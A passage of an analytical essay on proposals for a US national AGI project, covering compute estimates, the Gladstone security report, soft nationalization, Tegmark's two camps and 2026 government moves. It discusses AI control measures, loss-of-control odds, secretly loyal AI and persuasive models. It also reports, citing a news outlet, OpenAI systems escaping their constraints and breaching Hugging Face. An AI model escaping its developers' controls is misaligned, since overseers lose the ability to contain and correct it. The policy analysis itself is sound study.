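Multiplying these gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 5,700 times what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. A separate estimate based on Nvidia's expected sales gives 3 × 10²⁹. Berg and Ho's headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹, lies between the two and is about 10,000 times GPT-4's total. Using the Manhattan Project's share of GDP instead of Apollo's would halve the first result, to about 2,800 times GPT-4's total.

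Electricity did not seem to be an obstacle. The chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, but power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could give the project priority. Berg and Ho concluded that the project could bring training runs of this size forward by about two years, and that pooling the companies' computing power would account for about one of those years even without much other help. But they noted that developers normally run many smaller experiments before a big increase in scale, and these take time however much money is available. A war over Taiwan, which might prompt the government to start a project, could also cut off the project's supply of chips.

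Private spending has since overtaken the budget Berg and Ho imagined, which was $732 billion over three years. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending that year, up from $410 billion in 2025. The comparison overstates the companies' advantage, since they divide the money four ways and spend much of it on serving customers. Still, a government project would now add little by matching Apollo's budget. It could add more by putting the companies' chips under one management, the step Hadshar and Davidson thought most dangerous.

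### The Gladstone report

Gladstone AI's *America's Superintelligence Project*, published in April 2025, contained the most detailed plan for protecting a project. Jeremie and Edouard Harris wrote it after spending a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and executives, data-centre builders and constitutional lawyers. They left open whether the government should own the project and concentrated on what could go wrong with it.

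In November 2024 they toured an AI data centre with former special forces soldiers and intelligence professionals. One of the soldiers said an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The data centre's security chief estimated that repairs would take at least six months. The facility was worth about $2 billion, and the fix would have cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

The equipment was another weakness. Most transformer substations contain Chinese-made parts, which could give a saboteur access. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controllers that monitor servers and keep running when the servers are switched off. The Harrises expected that Chinese intelligence was already targeting that company.

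Security inside the AI companies was no better. A former OpenAI researcher described two flaws that together would have let someone copy the company's most valuable model weights unnoticed. He said managers knew about both for months and did nothing. At another lab, researchers joked that theirs was the leading Chinese AI lab because China was probably spying on everything they did.

The Harrises concluded that the United States would have no lead over China until it secured its labs. The security specialists they interviewed thought China might wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, then copy its work, sabotage its data centres and build superintelligence on its own.

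This evidence is hard to check. Most of the witnesses are anonymous, the Harrises blacked out many details, and people who have spent their careers in espionage may be too quick to suspect it. The claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading lab is an expert judgement that the public version does not prove. The data-centre visit is better evidence, because the man responsible for the building's security confirmed how long the damage would last.

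If the Harrises are right, good security will be expensive. Several teams had provisionally concluded that no existing data centre could be made secure enough. The government would need to build a new one, far from cities and with parts from trusted suppliers. Hadshar and Davidson had seen no reason in principle why the government couldn't protect several projects, though they admitted they were not security experts. Protecting several would be much harder if each one needed a new site.

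Strict vetting would also keep some of the best researchers out of the project. A senior researcher at one lab said that well over half of its researchers were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. The intelligence officers in the report said that the Chinese government pressures people through relatives and property in China. The Harrises did not want to exclude foreigners altogether, and suggested expanding a programme that lets US national laboratories hire them.

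The Harrises took loss of control more seriously than the Commission had. AI alignment researchers typically told them that the chance of losing control of a superintelligence was between 10% and 80%. They based that range on conversations with only twelve current or former lab researchers, but found no difference between those with a financial interest in the labs and those without one. They wanted the project to meet several conditions:

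- Leaders responsible for strategy, security and AI control would all have to approve any training run likely to produce a powerful weapon.
- A full-time expert on AI control would report directly to the head of the project and have some authority over development.
- Researchers could take their worries straight to project leaders and government overseers, with legal protection, because some labs filtered what officials heard.
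- The government would pay for security, oversight and research on control, which private investors have little reason to fund.
- The project could stop if it found a serious security breach, if control looked too difficult, or if oversight was failing.

They suggested that the Department of Energy supervise the work while the companies ran it from day to day. Private investors would keep funding more capable models in return for a share of the profits.

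The Harrises said they were optimistic that researchers could solve control well enough for such a project. This optimism is hard to reconcile with the odds their interviewees gave. Their fallback was to hold off on broader systems until they were confident of controlling them, and meanwhile to build only narrow tools that would give the United States a lasting advantage. They also hoped that better intelligence on Chinese AI would give the country "the choice not to build superintelligence at all".

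Another part of the plan works against that choice. The Harrises argued that defence alone could not protect the project, so it would have to attack and delay its Chinese rivals from the first day. They accepted that this could escalate, but thought China would respond to a private American superintelligence too. They dismissed cooperation for now because no national security professional they had met took it seriously, but they wanted the project to help develop chips that could one day verify a treaty. Hadshar and Davidson had feared that a single project would provoke earlier and stronger attacks. A project that began by sabotaging China's would be even more likely to provoke them.

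### Apollo as the model

Chessen and Martell (2025) argued almost the opposite that same month in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, published in Lawfare. They supported a large national programme but wanted it to be public, civilian and useful to ordinary people, as they believed Apollo had been. Matt Chessen was a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell had been the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer.

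They thought a secret military project would make the public distrust AI. They cited nuclear power as a cautionary example. By their count, it had killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but it lost public support partly because people associated it with bombs. They also doubted that the United States would win a contest to build power stations and data centres. China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was expanding its electricity generation five times as fast as the United States.

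Their programme would spread AI through schools and small businesses, develop civilian uses such as health care, and fund alternatives to the methods companies already favoured. It would also fund safety and security research, build up national data, expand energy production and use diplomacy to avoid a dangerous escalation with China.

This plan follows from Chessen and Martell's view that AGI will be a general-purpose technology and will most benefit the country that uses it most widely. They called the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided. Someone who expects a superintelligence to defeat any army would see little sense in spreading it as quickly as possible. Chessen and Martell wanted safety research to prevent serious accidents and keep the public's trust, and did not discuss AI escaping human control. Apollo was also a race against the Soviet Union, so the name would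 not by itself reassure Beijing.

### Control without ownership

A government could also gain control of the labs gradually, without announcing a project. Cheng and Katzke (2024) had predicted this in *Soft Nationalization* in August 2024, four months before Katzke co-wrote *The Manhattan Trap*. They thought Washington was unlikely to take over an industry with more than $1 trillion in private funding. Google and Microsoft had built their plans around AI, and Nvidia alone was worth about $3 trillion. Cheng and Katzke expected officials to tighten their control of the labs as security fears grew.

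*Soft Nationalization* describes thirteen kinds of control. The government could, for example, monitor a lab's daily work, vet its customers, restrict what researchers publish or which countries they work for, decide who gets computing power, or buy shares. In one scenario, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of American researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, and the government responds with relatively mild controls.

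Hadshar and Davidson also rejected the idea that a single project was inevitable. Rising training costs would reduce the number of companies, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. The government could protect its interests through contracts and partnerships.

Akash, who had pressed Tegmark on China, was not convinced. He thought that if officials became frightened enough of superintelligence, they would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles and end up with full nationalization or something very like it. The reply was that controlling AI is different from owning it, and that officials might take three to five years to become as worried as safety researchers, using partial measures in the meantime. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI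 Labs?*, a dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic in early 2026 brought the subject to public attention. The dispute was over the military's use of AI, which is closer to gradual control than to Aschenbrenner's merger.

Gradual control would not necessarily make AI safer. Cheng and Katzke did not expect the United States to slow down without an international agreement that included China. Officials would probably use their new powers to protect secrets and stay ahead, since those were the reasons for acquiring them.

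Other proposals would have shared control among countries, as Bengio's network of laboratories would. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) examined whether governments should develop AGI together and what the best workable version would look like. One note from this work tentatively favoured the idea and included a draft treaty, but Forethought published the series as unfinished research that it did not plan to continue. Shared control would make it harder for one president to take over the project, but the members would have to agree quickly in a crisis.

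MIRI favored an international halt over any of these designs. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* had considered a US national project as one of several possible futures and called it very dangerous. Overseeing the people in charge helps much less if nobody knows how to make the AI obey them.

### Who could check the project

Safety thinkers disagreed about who could restrain the project's leaders if researchers solved the problem of controlling AGI. Aschenbrenner, who trusted constitutional checks, pointed out in *Situational Awareness* that nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by giving private companies their own arsenals.

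Hadshar and Davidson replied that rival AI companies, unlike rival nuclear arsenals, can act as checks on one another. Someone inside a project might secretly train its AI to be loyal to them. A competing company would have experts able to discover this and a reason to expose it, but a merger would leave few such people outside the project. Competition also pushes companies to sell their best systems, which gives the rest of society powerful AI too, whereas a single project could keep its best systems to itself. A single project would probably also be closer to the White House, because a president has limited attention to divide among projects.

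A law could require a single project to let other companies adapt and sell its models, or forbid it from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. Hadshar and Davidson thought such rules would be weaker than competition, because a company with rivals has to sell its products to survive, whereas a government can change its policy. They had seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

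The Harrises wanted a strong American effort but shared this fear. They wrote that the checks American democracy relies on "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". A political appointee with a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. They looked to nuclear weapons for safeguards, such as requiring several people to approve a major decision, but noted that a nuclear officer can decide little more than where to aim and whether to launch, while someone using a superintelligence could ask it for almost anything. The AI might also persuade its overseers to do things they would normally refuse, so the Harrises wanted to stop anyone from using a highly persuasive model alone. Their security plan makes these safeguards harder to apply because it requires that few people know what is happening.

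Aschenbrenner's fear of a coup by a chief executive still applies, because rival companies can prevent one only if they are not far behind. An intelligence explosion might put one company out of reach within months, which also worried Hadshar and Davidson a great deal. They suggested making the leading company offer cheap access to nearly its best models, and sell its competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. But a government would have to enforce those rules against an extremely powerful company without taking that power for itself. They admitted that a good version of either a single project or several would depend on a competent government, and thought the difference between good and bad versions mattered more than the number of projects.

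One of their suggestions combines the two. A central project would train the largest models and test their safety, but would have to share models almost as good with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would remove the race to train the largest model and leave outsiders with AI strong enough to examine the project's work. However, sharing the models would also give Chinese spies several more places to steal them from.

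## October 2025 to December 2026: two declared camps and a different government course

Hadshar, Davidson and the Harrises had asked how to make a government project less dangerous if one came. Max Tegmark's October 2025 LessWrong post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, questioned whether anyone should be racing to superintelligence at all and divided AI safety people into two camps.

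Camp A wanted to race to superintelligence safely. Its members typically thought that capitalism, weak regulation or competition with China made superintelligence inevitable, so their own company or country should build it first. Camp B opposed the race because its members expected it to end in extinction, tyranny or a system nobody could control. Aschenbrenner's argument for The Project fits Tegmark's description of Camp A almost perfectly, though Tegmark did not mention him.

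Tegmark used a 2025 public statement to tell the camps apart. It called for a prohibition on superintelligence until developers could build it safely and the public wanted it. People from both camps, including Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had signed a 2023 warning about extinction. Tegmark invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the new statement, but none did. He did not conclude that everyone at those companies wanted to race. Someone at one of them had told Tegmark he would sign if he were not worried about his career.

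He also thought the camps differed over regulation, with Camp A preferring voluntary commitments and Camp B wanting binding safety standards like those for medicines. That describes the AI companies better than it describes supporters of a government project, and we cannot infer from someone's camp whether they want the state to build AGI. Aschenbrenner wanted to race under state control, while Bengio, who warned against a race, wanted governments to share authority over advanced AI.

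### Objections to the sorting

The commenter Raemon agreed that Tegmark had found a real disagreement, but disliked that the title told people to pick a side. Raemon also pointed out that Camp B combined people who never want superintelligence with people who would build it once it was safe. Others replied that this difference could wait, because both groups want the race to stop now. They cited PauseAI and Stop AI, two campaign groups that both want a moratorium but disagree about what should follow it.

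Some people did not fit either camp. One commenter wanted governments to try hard for global coordination and researchers to prepare for a race in case coordination failed, but thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop on its own. Someone with this view would support a treaty and might still work at a company that was racing. Another commenter proposed a third group for people who were unsure which strategy would work and wanted to fund both. A critic called this group "fake", claiming that almost nobody who professed the view acted on it.

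A commenter at OpenAI refused to sign the statement because nobody had agreed on what superintelligence was or how to separate work on it from other AI research. This person expected a prohibition to drive companies or nations to develop AI in secret, and thought that would be terrible for safety. If so, a ban could lead to the kind of secret state project that its supporters most fear.

One of the statement's defenders answered that it did not require a law, let alone centralised AI development, and that scientists had paused recombinant DNA research in 1975 through consensus and moral pressure. But governments did not expect recombinant DNA to let one country disarm all the others, so the precedent is weak for anyone who shares Aschenbrenner's military assumptions.

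A commenter who leaned towards Camp A thought its opponents had neglected politics. The commenter complained that Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called for an international ban without explaining how a treaty broader than any existing one would work while Russia was at war in Europe and China threatened Taiwan. The commenter would have taken a more limited proposal seriously, such as one like the New START treaty on nuclear weapons or the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The commenter also doubted that developers would get only one chance at superintelligence, and expected them to learn a lot from the systems that came just before it.

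Another commenter had once wanted to build superintelligence before someone evil did, but dropped that view after realising how hard alignment was. This is one person's account, but Aschenbrenner had also told Mowshowitz that his conclusions would change greatly if he were more pessimistic about alignment.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on the same site, proposed two plans instead of two camps. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make superintelligence go well even if the race continues. The writer, who was pessimistic about alignment, thought the plans were compatible. Far more money went to Plan 2, so an extra dollar might do more good on Plan 1 even if it was less likely to succeed. The writer worried that asking people to choose sides would push sincere supporters of Plan 2 closer to people who mainly wanted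 status and had convinced themselves they would build superintelligence most safely.

A commenter objected that the plans do conflict in practice, because someone who has given up on stopping the race and is confident about alignment has a reason to go faster. Government money worsens this conflict because, although a grant for alignment research can serve either plan, a crash program would make an agreement with China harder to reach.

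The discussion also produced a list of reasons why people who knew the pessimists' arguments rejected them. Some thought developers could keep an AI "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct it, by not making it too powerful. Others considered a sudden intelligence explosion unlikely, or expected a long pause to become unstable or to create a stifling bureaucracy. Some thought governments would agree to stop only after seeing a frightening demonstration, so they wanted to build such a system first, show it to world leaders and then use the lead to work on safety. This is close to Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" a lead, with a treaty at the end. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* doubted that even the optimistic case, in which the United States uses its whole lead for safety, would turn out better than an international halt.

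On the Effective Altruism Forum, a user who reposted Tegmark's article complained that Camp A had most of the movement's money, power and influence. Another user pointed to a poll of the forum's readers. Of 39 voters, 13% opposed ever building AGI, 26% wanted an immediate pause, 21% wanted a pause if AI crossed some threshold, and 31% preferred other regulation. Only 5%, or about two people, wanted to accelerate AI in a safe American lab, the option closest to The Project. The first user replied that no large donors or representatives of the main organisations had taken part. The poll therefore provides some evidence about ordinary readers but almost none about the people who advise officials.

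### Four beliefs behind the reactions

People who responded in 2024 and 2025 to the idea of an American project disagreed about whether to race, and also about how hard alignment is, what China would do, how far to trust the US government, and whether countries could check that others were keeping an agreement. The table compares their views on the last four questions. Garrison Lovely, who wrote in Obsolete that the Commission's evidence for a race was "threadbare", took a clear position on only one of the four.

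| Who, and what they favoured | Difficulty of alignment | China's intentions | Trust in the US government | Checking an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: The Project | Solvable with a lead and intense work | Will race once its leaders understand AGI | More than in companies | A cheat could win within months |
| Amodei: a democratic coalition | Mostly set aside in his 2024 essay | Autocracies would use AI for repression | Enough for close cooperation with companies | Not discussed |
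| Bensinger: an international ban | Too hard under present conditions | Little appetite for AGI | Doubted officials could manage the technical decisions | Possible at a few monitored computing centres |
| Mowshowitz: no push towards superintelligence | Probably fails, even with extra years | A public American push might provoke it | Wanted quiet help with security | At least a 50% chance in theory |
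| Tegmark: national safety standards | Nobody knows how to do it | Has its own reasons to stop uncontrollable AI | Expected self-interest to make it regulate | Not needed to begin |
| Lovely: no militarised race | No clear position | No public evidence of a race to AGI | No clear position | No clear position |
| Katzke and Futerman: mutual restraint | A race makes failure likelier | Would attack a project near success | Doubted democracy would survive victory | Feasible for very large projects |
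| Hadshar and Davidson: several projects | Below a 10% chance of catastrophe | Might merge its own companies in response | Feared one project would hold too much power | Not central to their argument |
| The Harrises: a secure American effort | Optimistic, despite their interviewees' odds | Would steal or sabotage American work | Wanted strong checks on its leaders | Not yet, but special chips might help |
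| Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang: deterrence by sabotage | A serious danger in a race | Would resist an American monopoly | Feared officials would gamble to avoid defeat | Needs inspections backed by threats |

Views about alignment separate Aschenbrenner from Bensinger and Tegmark, as we would expect from Tegmark's camps. Hadshar and Davidson, however, opposed a merger despite being fairly optimistic about alignment, because they distrusted whoever would run the project. The Harrises distrusted China, so they wanted an American effort despite the odds they had heard.

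### The Commission moves on from AGI

Michael Kuiken openly sponsored the Manhattan Project recommendation in the Commission's 2024 report, though Dean Ball had suspected that someone slipped it in as a trial balloon. Kuiken told Axios that he had put the idea to his fellow commissioners. He had advised them to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning.

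Jacob Helberg had claimed that China was racing, whereas Kuiken wanted the United States to act as if it might be behind, whatever the evidence showed. That is sensible when a precaution has few downsides, but a crash program could provoke the rival it was meant to guard against. His reasoning also gives China no way to reassure Washington, since it treats an absence of evidence as a sign that the agencies have missed something. Haydn Belfield had drawn the opposite lesson from the German bomb, arguing that people should be highly confident that a rival has a crash program before calling for their own.

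When Axios asked Kuiken about losing control of AGI, he said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, though he agreed that there were risks to confront along the way. He was comparing governments that could control their AGI, so he did not answer the question about losing control of it.

Congress was busy with budget legislation in February 2025, and by that November the Commission's own priorities had shifted. None of the ten most important recommendations in USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) publicly calls for an AGI program. One of the ten, on competition in advanced technology, is in a classified annex, so outsiders can't tell whether it concerns AGI.

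The Commission used the language of a race only for quantum computing. It proposed a national goal called "Quantum First" by 2030, and warned that whoever got there first might gain an irreversible advantage. In making this recommendation, it assumed that China was racing to build quantum computers able to break codes and was probably hiding its best work. Unlike Helberg in 2024, it acknowledged that this was an assumption.

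For AI, the Commission wanted to control access to chips. American companies would rent computing power to Chinese customers through the cloud instead of selling them the most advanced chips, and would have to identify those customers and report suspicious activity. The Commission also wanted the government to require tracking technology for controlled chips, to catch smugglers. Katzke and Futerman had hoped that controls on chips might help countries verify an agreement, so a measure meant to hold China back could also help people who want a treaty.

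The Luong paper of March 2026 still repeated the Commission's 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but it focused on Chinese factories. Open models need less computing power to run, and factories that use them generate valuable industrial data. Luong warned that limits on training chips might therefore not stop China from building an advantage in AI.

By August 2026, Kuiken also had a new priority, a national data strategy. He called it the Commission's most important recommendation in a Reuters interview, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 retold in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The Commission argued that American AI companies had largely used up the training text on the open internet, while China was collecting data from businesses, machines and the physical world that nobody could copy from websites. Kuiken had led a delegation to China the month before, the Commission's first visit in seven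 years, and complained of a cold reception. Denis Simon, an analyst of Chinese technology, said Beijing saw the Commission as a participant in American policy, so technology executives risked a lot by speaking to it frankly. The Commission's past recommendations may have made it harder to learn whether China was racing.

The USCC released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, with chapters on China's use of data and on its AI industry. The AI proposals reported in Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) were about Chinese models, chips and personal data, and none was for a program to build AGI. Companies that wanted to use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would need an independent security assessment and a time-limited permit for critical infrastructure and other sensitive uses. Exporters of advanced AI chips would have to show that sales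 to China did not take manufacturing capacity the United States needed.

The Commission also found that the gap in computing power between the two countries remained significant, mostly because of export controls, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers still trailed Nvidia, and Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia. A large gap weakens the case for a crash program, since a country that is well ahead has less need to hurry. Aschenbrenner could equally see the gap as a lead worth protecting.

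Members of Congress had similar worries. At a June 2026 hearing, lawmakers from both parties supported keeping the American lead in AI (Quaggin, 2026, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*). In a joint report that November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese AI models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked, but which later cost billions of dollars to remove. The committee found that the United States lacked an open-weight model as cheap and capable as customers wanted, and recommended building "the American alternative". Such a model, which many businesses could run, would be nearly the opposite of a secret superintelligence that only the government controls.

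In November 2025 the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, which it compared to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy would use the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data to speed up scientific discovery with AI. This was closer to the public, useful programme that Chessen and Martell wanted than to a race for AGI, because the government would apply AI to research and leave the AI labs in private hands.

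### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the summer and autumn of 2026, officials had a more direct reason to worry about AI. According to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints several times, beginning with a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Researchers warned of worse incidents, and voters pressed lawmakers to slow AI down.

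Trump relied on the companies to police themselves. At the White House in late September, technology executives signed a commitment to do so, which he called "morally binding". On September 29 he also ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allowed (Eastern Eye, *Trump's AI power move*). The order calls for a proposed federal definition of the new term. Because the term now covers systems already in use, an American official could take a ban on "superintelligence" to mean a ban on existing products. This confusion could strengthen the OpenAI employee's objection that the 2025 statement lacked a definition.

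On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other leaders were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. They would report to Trump and his chief of staff. In a post quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), Trump said the force would coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in superintelligence and would work with companies, consumers and religious organisations.

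The force's work is very different from Aschenbrenner's Project, despite the similar name. It will not be an AI research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Under its charter, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, it must review how the government learns of AI breaches and hacks, and recommend better responses under existing powers. It had 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's proper role, which would put the deadline around the start of February 2027.

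Clayton's explanation was much more familiar. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, adding that being first would make it easier to deal with the risks. Aschenbrenner had also argued that a lead makes AI safer, but he explained that the leader could use it to pause or to move computing power to alignment. Clayton was talking particularly about dangers from adversaries, and he did not say when the United States would slow down, which someone who fears losing control would want to know before accepting the argument.

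The appointment of an intelligence chief also fits GideonF's warning that officials would come to see AI as a contest between nations. But he had expected a national emergency to push ordinary regulation and company commitments aside. The administration instead combined talk of a race with voluntary commitments, and treating AI as a security matter had so far not led to a state laboratory or a crash program.

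### Talks with China

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, notes in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) that Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. In September, Axios reported that the two governments had agreed to a dialogue on "super intelligence". A few days later, according to Cybernews, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing the technology. Katzke and Futerman had suggested starting with talks like these, but they fall far short of inspections or limits on development.

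CNAS studied Chinese policy and concluded that AGI was becoming a higher priority for Beijing without being the main goal that it is in Silicon Valley. It also doubted that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate the other, because that country would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power at a reasonable cost. Both points count against an immediate crash program.

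CNAS wanted AGI on the agenda of talks with China, but it did not recommend trust. It also wanted technical ways to track who was getting close to AGI, and it wanted the government to rehearse stopping a Chinese AGI project and prepare to steal the technology if China got it first. Preparing to steal AGI may cost less than racing to build it, and it would make sense for a government that doubts AGI is near. It would also give Chinese officials good reason to believe that Aschenbrenner's American readers were planning to win the race to AGI.

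### Aschenbrenner's forecast of state involvement

Aschenbrenner expected Washington's mood to darken in 2026 or 2027 and The Project to begin by 2027 or 2028. By December 2026, the mood had largely darkened. There was no state laboratory, but this does not refute him, because his predicted start date had not yet passed.

He had suggested that a biological weapon or Chinese spying might alarm officials, but they were alarmed instead when AI systems broke out of their developers' controls. Bensinger would see that as a reason to stop building more powerful systems. The administration responded with a pledge from the companies and a promise to stay ahead.

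The accord could in principle be a step towards the "voluntary" merger of the labs that Aschenbrenner expected, since officials who find self-policing inadequate might demand more. But such officials seem more likely to turn next to the gradual government control that Cheng and Katzke described. A review of breaches under existing powers looks much more like gradual control than like a secure site in the desert.

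His predictions about China have held up less well. In 2026, readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued over whether the arms race he forecast had appeared. One saw no sign of it and thought Chinese labs mostly imitated American models. Another thought Chinese companies had become much more competitive since 2024, which counted somewhat in his favour, but found little evidence of a state push to build ever larger models. This reader noted that Beijing was even discouraging its companies from importing Nvidia chips, apparently to help Huawei, whereas a government in a hurry to reach AGI would probably have taken them.

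Aschenbrenner had also expected secret algorithms to protect the American lead, if the labs could keep them secret. The House Homeland Security Committee found that Chinese open-weight models performed close to the frontier, and that much of this apparent progress came from abilities extracted from American models. If a rival can learn from the answers a model gives its customers, guards, vetting and disconnected data centres will not fully protect that lead. The companies would also have to restrict who could use their products, which would cost them revenue, or the government would have to take the best models off the market. Taking them off the market would bring the government closer to The Project than anything it had done by the end of 2026.
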